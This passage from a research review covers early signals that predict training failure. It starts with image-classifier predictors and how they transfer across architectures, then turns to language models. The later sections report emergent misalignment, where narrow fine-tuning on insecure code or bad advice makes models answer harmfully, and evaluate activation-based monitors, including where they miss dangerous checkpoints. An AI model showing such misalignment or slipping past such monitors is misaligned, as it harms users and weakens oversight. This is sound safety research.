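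Unlike Monin's study, this one compares ordinary curves with internal signals. With the hyperparameters left out, adding gradient and weight measurements to the loss and accuracy curves raised R squared in all six combinations, by 0.060 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.005 for the perceptron on Fashion-MNIST. Adding the hyperparameters to the curves helped more, cutting the mean error for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from about 7.5 points to 4.0.

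For the same combination, the predictor missed 19 of 289 failures. Most of the missed runs looked reasonable for five epochs, then levelled off just below the threshold or collapsed to chance. A late collapse is hard to predict from early logs, even on familiar data.

### Moving the predictor to another architecture

Naik and colleagues then applied each fitted predictor, unchanged, to the test runs of the other five combinations. The table covers the transfers that kept the same dataset. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC for predicting whether a run ends above the median for its combination, followed by the Spearman correlation between forecast and actual accuracy.

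| Fitted on | Used on | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Small CNN | 0.992 / 0.93 | 0.986 / 0.90 |
| Small CNN | ResNet-18 | 0.988 / 0.97 | 0.979 / 0.90 |
| Perceptron | ResNet-18 | 0.935 / 0.86 | 0.966 / 0.90 |
| Perceptron | Small CNN | 0.961 / 0.82 | 0.961 / 0.89 |
| Small CNN | Perceptron | 0.886 / 0.91 | 0.974 / 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 | Perceptron | 0.716 / 0.60 | 0.980 / 0.94 |

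Predictors lost almost no performance when moved between the two convolutional networks. The clear outlier is the move from ResNet-18 to the perceptron on CIFAR-10. The reverse direction worked on CIFAR-10 and both directions worked on Fashion-MNIST, so the two architectures are not generally incompatible. With 747 test runs, the standard error of the 0.716 is only about 0.02, so the choice of test runs doesn't explain the poor result. The result could still be specific to one fitted predictor, since each combination had only one.

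Naik and colleagues have no confirmed explanation. They suggest that the perceptron's low maximum accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not fit whatever pattern marks success in a convolutional network. The learning rate, one of the predictor's inputs, is another possible cause. They tuned its range separately for each architecture because different rates destabilize different networks.

The number of differences between two situations is also a poor guide to how well a predictor will transfer. The ResNet-18 predictor from CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 0.716 on CIFAR-10 perceptrons, where only the architecture had changed, but 0.904 on Fashion-MNIST perceptrons, where the dataset had changed too.

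### A wrong scale and a changed relation

Suppose a predictor forecasts accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% for three runs that end at 70%, 80% and 90%. Every forecast is 30 points too low but the order is right, so this is a *scale failure*. If the runs instead end at 90%, 80% and 70%, the signals no longer relate to accuracy as they did in the past runs. This is a *relation failure*, and adding a constant to the forecasts won't fix it.

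Three of the transfers show how the two differ. "Own error" is the mean error of a predictor fitted to the same combination it is used on.

| Fitted on | Used on | Mean error (points) | Own error (points) | Rank correlation | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 9.4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.716 |
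| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 31.3 | 3.8 | 0.52 | 0.922 |

A predictor trained on perceptrons mostly gets the scale wrong when applied to ResNet-18. Its forecasts are far off, but it puts the runs in roughly the right order. A predictor trained on ResNet-18 and applied to perceptrons has half the mean error but ranks the runs much worse. Comparing mean errors is misleading here because the perceptrons' accuracies vary less, with a standard deviation of about 16 points against 30 for ResNet-18, as implied by the reported errors and R squared values.

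The move between datasets is harder to classify. ResNet-18's median accuracy was 66.8% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST, and Naik and colleagues conclude that this difference in scale is the main cause of the 31.3-point error. But if the forecasts were just 21.8 points lower than those of a good predictor, the mean error would be at most 21.8 + 3.8 = 25.6 points. The rank correlation was also lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.96 for Fashion-MNIST's own predictor, and rescaling the forecasts without changing their order cannot raise it.

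The AUC of 0.922 is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from a separate model that only separates the better half of the runs from the worse half. A ranking that separated the halves perfectly but ordered the runs at random within each would have a rank correlation of 0.75. The accuracy forecasts had a lower rank correlation than that, so they misjudged the order of the runs as well as the scale of the accuracies.

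The mean error was also much smaller in the opposite direction, at 10.7 points when the predictor was fitted to Fashion-MNIST runs and tested on CIFAR-10 runs. The type of predictor may partly explain the difference, because tree ensembles seldom predict values far outside the range of outcomes they were fitted to. If few of the CIFAR-10 runs came near 90%, a predictor fitted to them could hardly predict 90% for a Fashion-MNIST run.

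### What a few new runs can repair

A developer can repair a scale failure with a handful of completed runs on the new architecture, by fitting

actual accuracy ≈ c + d·(forecast accuracy).

If the forecasts scatter around this line by about 6 points, as they did for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten runs give its height with a standard error of about 2 points near the middle of their range. Ranking runs of the same new architecture doesn't require the repair, but a yes-or-no flag does, because the old threshold may now flag every run or none.

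Rescaling the output does not fix a relation failure. The developer has to refit the predictor using runs of the new architecture. A few runs may not be enough to notice the problem. If ten new runs give a rank correlation of 0.6, the true value could be from about −0.1 to 0.9. With fifty runs, the range narrows to roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

Some apparent changes in the relation between inputs and accuracy may instead come from a difference in input scale. Suppose the fitted trees predict lower accuracy when weight-norm growth exceeds 0.5, and every perceptron run exceeds 0.5. All the perceptron runs then follow the same branch, so the predictor can't use differences in growth to rank them, even if growth still tracks accuracy. The ranking gets worse just as it would if the relation had changed, but putting the inputs on a common scale could fix it without any new outcomes. This could explain the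 0.716, but Naik and colleagues didn't test a fix that would show whether it does.

All these repairs take more work when the target is OOD accuracy, because each new run must finish training and then be tested on labelled data from the shifted distribution.

### Detecting faults in unfamiliar programs

Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, studied transfer with a different prediction target, whether the training code contains a fault. Jahan repaired 59 programs from Stack Overflow so that they ran, then used 27 automatic code changes to create faulty versions, for example with a bad learning rate or the wrong loss function. Jahan kept a faulty version only if the fault clearly changed test accuracy over 15 repeated trainings. The resulting dataset contains 9,845 faulty and 4,382 correct runs of feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks.

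The logs contain 30 values per epoch, covering loss, accuracy, weights, gradients, activations and hardware use. Jahan summarized each value in six statistics over the whole run and fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to these statistics. The main score is the Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no labels. It is 0 for a detector that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one.

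| Architecture left out of fitting | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 0.568 |
| Convolutional | 0.218 | 0.566 |
| Feedforward | 0.210 | 0.563 |
| Recurrent | 0.198 | 0.559 |

Leaving an architecture out of the fitting data reduced balanced accuracy very little, but accuracy was only 0.568 with all three architectures included, against 0.5 for chance. Some kinds of fault barely alter the loss curve, which limits any detector that relies on it.

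Jahan's data split probably matters too. Jahan used all runs of a given program either for fitting or for testing, so even the result in the top row comes from programs the detector had never seen, which differ in data, task and network size. The 0.227 may therefore already include most of the effect of unfamiliarity, before any architecture is left out. Naik and colleagues ran a much easier test, on new settings of the same architecture and dataset, so their 0.99 and Jahan's 0.57 do not measure the same ability.

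### Leaving out whole families

Three architectures are too few to show how often transfer fails. *ONNX-Net* (Qin, Auras and colleagues, 2025) uses about 650,000 networks from several public collections, each with its own rules for building networks. It converts each architecture into a text description and fine-tunes a language model to predict ID accuracy from that description, without using a training record. It then tests the predictor on a collection left out of the fitting data.

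The measure of success is Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the right order.

| Collection tested | τ with all collections in the fitting data | τ with this one left out |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.772 | 0.529 |
| NATS-Bench | 0.788 | 0.390 |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 0.691 | 0.508 |
| hNAS-Bench-201 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
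| einspace | 0.477 | 0.301 |

The predictor did substantially worse on four of the five collections when their own examples were left out of the fitting data. On NATS-Bench, the share of pairs it ordered correctly fell from 89% to 70%. On the fifth, hNAS-Bench-201, it did slightly better without that collection's examples. It also did better on several collections when some other collection was left out, so more varied fitting data does not always help.

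### When pooling architectures reverses a signal

Putting runs of many architectures into one analysis can also avoid the transfer problem, but the overall trend can then be the opposite of the trend within each architecture, which is known as *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose three shallow networks have signal values of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%, while three deep ones have values of 6, 7 and 8 and accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%. A higher signal goes with higher accuracy within each architecture but with lower accuracy across all six networks, because the deep networks have higher signals and lower accuracies than the shallow ones.

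Entrants in a 2020 competition at the NeurIPS conference had to propose a measure that predicts how well trained networks generalize to ordinary test data. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed about 150 of the competition's networks. The networks were grouped by depth, and those in the same group differed mainly in their training settings.

Martin and Mahoney compared two properties of a layer's weight matrix W. One is its scale, measured by λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which is the square of the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. The other is the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, measured by the exponent α of a power law λ^(−α) fitted to its upper end. They averaged log λ_max and α over a network's layers. Traditional learning theory suggests that better networks have a smaller λ_max, and Martin and Mahoney's theory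 predicts a smaller α.

The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and test accuracy for networks trained on house numbers (SVHN). The combined measure multiplies α by log λ_max in each layer before averaging.

| Group | log λ_max | α | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |
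| 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
| Direction over all groups together | Negative | Positive | Negative |

Across all the networks, a small λ_max was associated with high accuracy, as traditional theory suggests. Within groups, the relation was reversed or absent. For α, the relation matched the theory within groups but not in the pooled data. Someone who used the pooled trend in either measure to choose among runs of a given architecture would keep the wrong ones.

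The combined measure, which Martin and Mahoney had helped develop earlier, correlated in the same direction within groups and overall. They suggest that this explains its success on large collections of published networks. But on the competition's CIFAR-10 networks, where neither of its parts reversed direction, the combined measure was nearly useless in five of the six groups, with τ between −0.06 and 0.10. In the sixth group τ was 0.70, the opposite direction from SVHN. Multiplying two signals with opposite faults may cancel the faults in one collection of networks but remove useful information in another.

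A developer choosing between architectures can use the correlation pooled across them, but a developer watching several runs of one architecture needs the correlation within it. A flag for failing runs is normally meant for the second purpose, so a pooled correlation is little evidence of how well it works. A simple check is to subtract each architecture's average from both the signal and the accuracy before calculating the correlation. If the correlation disappears, the signal only reflected differences between architectures.

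### Ranking vision transformers under shift

The studies so far in this section predict ID accuracy or faults. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* looks at how architecture relates to accuracy under shift, using 3,000 vision transformers (1,000 in each of three sizes) and eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Training each network separately would have taken far too much compute, so the networks come from three "supernets". A supernet contains every architecture of its size, and the networks taken from it inherit their weights from its single training run.

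ID accuracy only weakly predicted the ranking under most of the shifts. The correlation was strongest on ImageNet-P, which changes the images least. Architectures with the best ID accuracy for their number of weights generally did not have the best OOD accuracy.

This does not contradict accuracy on the line, because the networks' ID accuracies were too close together for a line to rank them well, as with runs that differ only by seed. For the three sizes, ID accuracy spanned 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points, while accuracy on shifted data spanned an average of 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points, with a maximum of 11.85 on one shift.

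The benchmark also tests the training-free scores mentioned earlier, which usually come from the gradients or activations of an untrained network. The table gives Kendall's τ, averaged over the three sizes and, for OOD accuracy, over the eight shifted datasets.

| Score | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Number of arithmetic operations | 0.47 | 0.35 |
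| DSS (designed for vision transformers) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| AutoProx-A (designed for vision transformers) | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| CroZe (designed for adversarial robustness) | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SNIP | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Grasp | 0.15 | 0.12 |

None of the specialized scores did better than a count of the weights. The averages also combine very different results across shifts. For the number of weights, τ was 0.59 on ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers), 0.27 on corrupted images and −0.08 on ImageNet-D. ImageNet-D contains only generated images that classifiers found hard, and τ there was close to zero or slightly negative for every score.

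The most informative property was the *embedding dimension*, the number of values the network uses to represent each image patch. Its τ with OOD accuracy was 0.65 for the medium-sized networks when depth was fixed and the other design choices were nearly constant. The researchers also trained a standard transformer separately and tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Raising the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 increased accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers lowered it to 37.8%. They report no spread between repeated runs, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

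A training signal meant to identify robust transformers should therefore predict robustness better than the embedding dimension and the number of weights, which are easy to look up. This benchmark can't be used to test such a signal because its 1,000 networks of each size share one training run and so have no separate training records.

### Building a predictor for new architectures

Signals that mean the same thing in every network are a sensible starting point, such as confidence and entropy, which transferred best in Monin's test. The highest possible entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 with two classes and ln 10 = 2.30 with ten, so a predictor used on both should divide entropy by its maximum. Even a signal that means the same thing in two networks may relate differently to failure in each. Naik and colleagues could use their existing runs to check how much such signals help, by fitting a predictor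 on ResNet-18 with only loss and accuracy as inputs and then testing it on the perceptron.

Other signals can be put on a common scale within each architecture. Yang and colleagues do this in their work on forecasting ID accuracy, where any single score tends to fail on some collection. A score that mostly reflects a network's size, for instance, works when size varies and fails when the wiring does. They replace each score by its percentile rank among the networks of the same collection,

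r_i(a) = rank_i(a)/N,

where N is the number of networks and the best network under score i has rank N. They add up the logarithms of these ranks over the scores. Before doing so, they compare each score with the consensus of the others and drop one that points the opposite way. This can remove a reversed signal without any accuracy labels, as long as most of the signals have kept their direction. If most of them reverse together, the check would remove the wrong ones.

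When applied to training runs, this normalization needs several runs of the new architecture but not their outcomes. But it hides faults that all the runs share. If every run relies on a shortcut, each one looks normal next to the others, and half still rank above the median.

Tests should use whole families of architectures that were left out of the predictor's training data, because a random split puts runs of the same architecture in both the training and test sets. The number of families then matters more than the number of runs, and Naik and colleagues have only three architectures across their 23,788 runs. The worst result matters as much as the average. In their six transfers between architectures on CIFAR-10, the average AUC is 0.91 but the lowest is 0.716. Results should also be listed separately for each family, because they can differ. For example, the geometric markers of Chou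 and colleagues did worse on transformers than on convolutional networks.

Finally, the developer can withhold a forecast when a run's signals fall outside the range of the fitting data. This would catch the weight-growth example above, but not an architecture whose signals fall within that range and have a different relationship to failure. The developer could catch some of those cases by fitting separate predictors to different architectures and withholding the forecast when they disagree about a new run. On CIFAR-10 perceptrons, the predictors from ResNet-18 and the small CNN had AUCs of 0.716 and 0.886, so they must have ranked many runs differently, and the disagreement would have been visible before any perceptron had finished training. Agreement is weaker evidence, because predictors fitted to two convolutional networks can make the same errors. The reported results also have to include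 the withheld forecasts, since a predictor can look very accurate if it is scored only on easy cases.

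## Signals from the training of language models

Most of the predictors so far come from image classifiers, which have a single task and a training set that somebody can describe. A language model usually goes through several rounds of training. In *pretraining* it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Later rounds of fine-tuning teach it to answer questions, refuse harmful requests or do a specialised job.

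### What counts as out-of-distribution

Pretraining text is so varied that almost any prompt resembles something in it. Calling a prompt "out of distribution" (OOD) therefore means little for a language model unless the stage of training is specified. For example, a request for marriage advice is far from the fine-tuning data of a model fine-tuned on programming exercises, but the model's pretraining text contains plenty of marriage advice.

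This also makes failures harder to interpret. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point out that a fine-tuned model can behave badly on new prompts because it generalized from the fine-tuning data, or because it lost some of its earlier safety training and fell back on patterns from pretraining.

Researchers define failure under distribution shift case by case. Some train small models on artificial text, so that they control every sentence, and test the models on sentence structures left out of training. Others fine-tune a large model on a narrow dataset and count harmful answers to unrelated questions, so they measure harmfulness rather than accuracy. The strongest forecast from fine-tuning dynamics, however, does not involve distribution shift.

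### Accuracy before memorization

In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (2025), Kang, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. After a few epochs, a model can often recite nearly all the solutions, so its training accuracy is close to 100% whether or not it can solve new problems. They instead measured how well the model solved each training problem before it started reciting its solution.

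After every epoch they record two numbers for each training problem. One is the model's accuracy, the share of its sampled answers that end in the right result. The other is the *perplexity* of the worked solution,

exp(−(1/n)·log P(solution | question)),

where n is the number of tokens in the solution. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token of the solution a probability of 1, and it is higher the less expected the solution is. A problem counts as memorized when its perplexity is at or below a threshold p.

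Let A(k) be the accuracy on one problem after epoch k, and let M(k) equal A(k) if the problem is not yet memorized and zero if it is. The *pre-memorization train accuracy* after epoch m is

min{ max over k ≤ m of M(k), A(m) }.

Suppose accuracy on a problem is 20%, 60%, 90% and 100% over four epochs, while perplexity is 2.0, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.0. With p = 1.3, only the first two epochs count, because perplexity is still above p, so the score is 60%. A problem scores zero if the model solves it only once it can recite the solution. The average score over all training problems is the forecast of test accuracy.

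An earlier version of the work, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024), gives an R squared for each combination of model and dataset. For Llama3 8B it was 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH, and for Gemma2 9B it was 0.97 on GSM8K and 0.88 on MATH. The published abstract gives 0.9 or more for all of them.

These values come from 11 to 14 runs per combination, with several checkpoints from each run. Within a combination, the highest learning rate was 400 or 1,000 times the lowest, which makes the runs easier to tell apart. No two runs differed only by seed. Kang and colleagues don't report how well the learning rate and number of epochs alone would predict test accuracy.

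Choosing the threshold p requires test labels. Kang and colleagues try many values and keep the one whose scores best match measured test accuracy. One to three runs are enough to choose p, and the chosen value then works on new runs of the same pretrained model and dataset, but a different model or task requires a new threshold.

Kang and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so this is a forecast of ID accuracy, like Baker's regression. It shows that the history of a run can contain information that final training accuracy lacks, but not which models would stay accurate on a different kind of problem, such as one padded with irrelevant facts.

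One of their experiments comes closer to testing distribution shift. They began the model's answers to training questions with a phrase such as "First" or "We know that", which steered the model away from the memorized wording. Accuracy fell substantially from almost perfect, and it fell much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy. Pre-memorization accuracy therefore helps to separate recited answers from robust ones. But the questions were still training questions, and the experiment compares problems within one model, whereas predicting which networks will fail requires comparing models.

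Kang and colleagues also compared their measure with older ones, but on only one model and dataset, Llama3 8B on GSM8K. Their measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training and test accuracy, compared with −0.72 for gradient variance, 0.59 for distance from the starting weights and −0.04 for average thresholded confidence (ATC). The last figure is weak evidence about ATC, because they calculated its scores on training questions, many of which the model had memorized, instead of on unlabelled test questions.

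### Same data, different grammar

Changing the random seed can move a small language model's accuracy under distribution shift from 0% to 100%, whereas it moved the accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier by a few points.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit all the training examples. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the *hierarchical rule*, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions on the out-of-distribution (OOD) sentences. For example, the hierarchical rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

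Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several data mixtures. Every model reached 100% accuracy on familiar sentence types, and training loss and ID accuracy followed similar curves across seeds. On the OOD sentences, some runs settled at 100% accuracy, others at 0%, and others kept shifting between the two rules.

The training data determine how likely a model is to learn the hierarchical rule. Training also included copying statements, and none of the 50 seeds learned the rule unless some of those statements had a clause in the middle, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". With at least 50 different sentence structures of this kind, training reliably settled on the hierarchical rule, while with 5 to 20 it was unstable. A developer could therefore predict some outcomes from the training set before the run starts. For data mixtures where the outcome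 varies by seed, the developer needs a signal from the run itself, and loss and accuracy can't provide it.

To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes in OOD accuracy,

TV = (1/|T|) Σ_t |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where T is the set of checkpoints. This *total variation* is not a source-side signal, because it requires labelled OOD sentences. It is also near zero both for a run that settles on the right rule and for one that settles on the wrong rule.

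If OOD accuracy is still fluctuating when an unstable run ends, the final value depends partly on the step at which training stopped. Any prediction that the run will fail can then be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next.

### Predicting the rule from attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of the rule inside the finished models. Language models are usually transformers, which contain *attention heads*. Each head assigns weights that determine how much information one position in the text takes from each earlier position, and these weights are easy to record on familiar data.

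In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The models differed in depth, width, strength of weight decay and seed. Two rules fit the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts it if the brackets are properly nested. The out-of-distribution strings, such as ")(", have equal numbers but bad nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

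A position breaks the nesting rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if its attention weights separate the positions that break the rule from those that don't, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. They predict that a model with such a head will use the nesting rule on OOD strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so an alarm that flagged every model without one would wrongly flag the other 32%.

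Li and colleagues also tested whether attention predicts the rule better than the training settings do, a comparison missing from the work on geometric markers. The table gives the ROC-AUC on models left out of the fitting.

| Predictor | Random split | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

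For someone who has already trained models with the same settings, the settings are enough to predict out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. When the settings are new, they are almost useless as predictors, but attention still carries some information. General attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted OOD performance as well as the hierarchical heads did, although they don't measure nesting. Fitting predictors to these statistics requires OOD results from other models.

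The second experiment uses 79 models trained on the question task with the same architecture and hyperparameters. They differ essentially only by seed, and all are perfect on familiar sentences. Here the sign is a head in the first three layers that puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted the OOD rule with an AUC of 0.76. The standard error is roughly 0.05, so the signal is probably real. Neither the geometric markers nor circuit alignment has passed a test like this on runs that differ only by seed.

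It would still give only a weak warning of failure. Of the 79 models, 59 had the head. The counts below are derived from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report, with success defined as OOD accuracy above 50%.

| | Mostly correct rule | Mostly wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

Flagging models without the head would catch 12 of the 26 failures and raise a false alarm on 8 of the 53 sound models.

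A sign can predict which rule a model follows without causing the model to follow it. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention weights in the bracket models, so that every earlier position counted equally, some models with hierarchical heads got worse on OOD strings and others got better. In the question models, flattening the heads that predicted the rule changed almost nothing. A developer therefore can't assume that adding or removing such a head would change the model's behaviour.

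Some failures may show few signs on familiar data. Of the 30 one-layer bracket models trained without weight decay, 18 judged OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only where it caused errors on the training data. Checkpoints saved early in training might reveal the rule, but the attention study used only finished models.

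### When narrow fine-tuning causes broad harm

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a failure called *emergent misalignment*. These questions are OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, and researchers usually measure the failure by having another language model grade the answers.

Emergent misalignment is not universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Two of the 12 were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds, and three with only one. The seed may have mattered for those three, but a significant result with one seed and a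 non-significant result with the other don't establish a difference between the seeds. Across all 13 models, the effect tended to be larger in larger models (correlation 0.67).

**Progress on the task.** Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. By the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, they had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and five of them had learned at least 90%. Stopping when the task is nearly learned is therefore a promising rule that needs only the training record. But that checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 out of 40, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it by testing behaviour. Changes too small to be statistically significant could also have gone unnoticed.

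**Training loss.** Working mostly with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues found that lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. Loss is therefore informative when the data are known to be harmful, but it also falls during harmless fine-tuning, so loss alone can't distinguish the two kinds of run.

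*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Arnold and Lörch in which the norm (size) of the gradient peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. This is the closest parallel to Monin's advance warning. The peak would be a useful warning only if it were absent or different in harmless runs.

### Persona vectors and seven traits

Other researchers look at a model's activations while it processes a prompt. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". Researchers choose a trait, then find its direction by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait with those when it shows the opposite.

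Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extend this to seven traits, also named in advance: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they write five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combine each with 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two kinds of instruction, the direction for the trait is

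d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

They find the directions once, before fine-tuning. Then, every ten steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations, and calculate how far the average has moved along each of the seven directions. A random forest uses these distances to predict the share of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the measured share is above 6%.

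Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate forecast for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on four datasets. They tested the forecasts on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets. The table compares the seven traits with other inputs, including a persona vector for "evil" that they built in the style of Chen and colleagues.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | ROC-AUC |
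|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the weight changes, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the weight changes, total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven traits did best, but part of their lead over the persona vector comes from the type of forecast. The persona vector's row uses a linear regression, and with that method the seven traits had an AUC of 0.936, no better than the single vector. The choice of traits also mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints even with a random forest.

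The test is also easier than its 468 checkpoints suggest. The model became dangerous in all 24 runs on the two datasets of bad advice and in none of the 12 runs on the third dataset, so the name of the dataset would have predicted the outcome of every run. A further experiment compared dangerous and harmless advice on extreme sports, written for the same prompts. The forecasts missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so they do more than detect that a model has changed. But the training data again determined which runs became dangerous, and nobody has shown that the method can identify which random seeds will produce a dangerous model when the dataset is the same.

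The monitor also gives little advance warning. It fired before the model crossed the 6% threshold in 4 of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead was zero steps. Detecting current behaviour with the monitor takes fewer resources than generating and grading answers, so it is useful for deciding when to run a full test.

The monitor's signal is also not strictly source-side, because the 115 prompts cover casual, emotional and ethical topics. They resemble the unrelated questions on which emergent misalignment appears more than they resemble the fine-tuning data. The monitor therefore uses roughly the same kind of data as ATC, unlabelled examples from something like the target distribution. Loss and weight changes, the two inputs in the table that require only the training run, did worse, although the layer-by-layer weight changes came fairly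 close.

### Moving the monitor to other models

Signals from language model training fail to transfer in ways that resemble the failures in image classifiers. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to fine-tuning all the weights instead of a small set of added weights, its AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold, apparently because the scale of its scores had changed.

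The forecast transferred well to Phi-4, a larger model with 14 billion weights, but on Qwen 2.5, which is the same size, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. A linear regression missed 34.5%, and refitting the random forest to Qwen's own runs reduced its misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting did not make it reliable.

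The data used to fit the monitor have to include runs that went wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld all three datasets of harmful advice, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, because the extreme-sports runs provided other examples of failure. When they withheld those runs too, it missed 68%.

### How solid the internal signs are

Researchers sometimes name the trait only after finding a feature linked to it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) starts from a large set of features extracted from a model's activations, selects the one that most strongly steers the model towards misalignment, and names it the "toxic persona" after examining what activates it. Choosing the best of many features after seeing the outcome makes a good score easier to get, so such a feature needs testing on new runs before anyone relies on it as a warning.

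*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides causal evidence that directions of this kind contribute to misalignment. Removing a small set of them from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, whereas removing random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. This evidence is stronger than that for Li's attention heads, which could predict a rule without supporting it. The experiment supports an intervention, but it doesn't show how early or how reliably the same directions could be used to predict misalignment.

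*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives more reason for scepticism. In its experiments, internal representations moved back and forth throughout fine-tuning, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Misalignment also depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. The seven-trait monitor did well on data from the established emergent-misalignment experiments, so quirks of those datasets could explain some of its success.

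Zhang and colleagues found that activations can also help predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. That could help a developer decide what to test, but it doesn't rank training runs.

A limited search of research papers in October 2026 found no 2026 study that tested an internal warning signal during the fine-tuning of a model above 14 billion weights, or of any model released in 2026. Schreiber and Goldstein tested much larger models, but they tracked behaviour and task progress, not activations. This gap matters because they found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in open models above 200 billion weights. Nghiem and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and they leave open whether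 the same signs appear in reinforcement learning.

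## Testing a warning signal and setting its threshold

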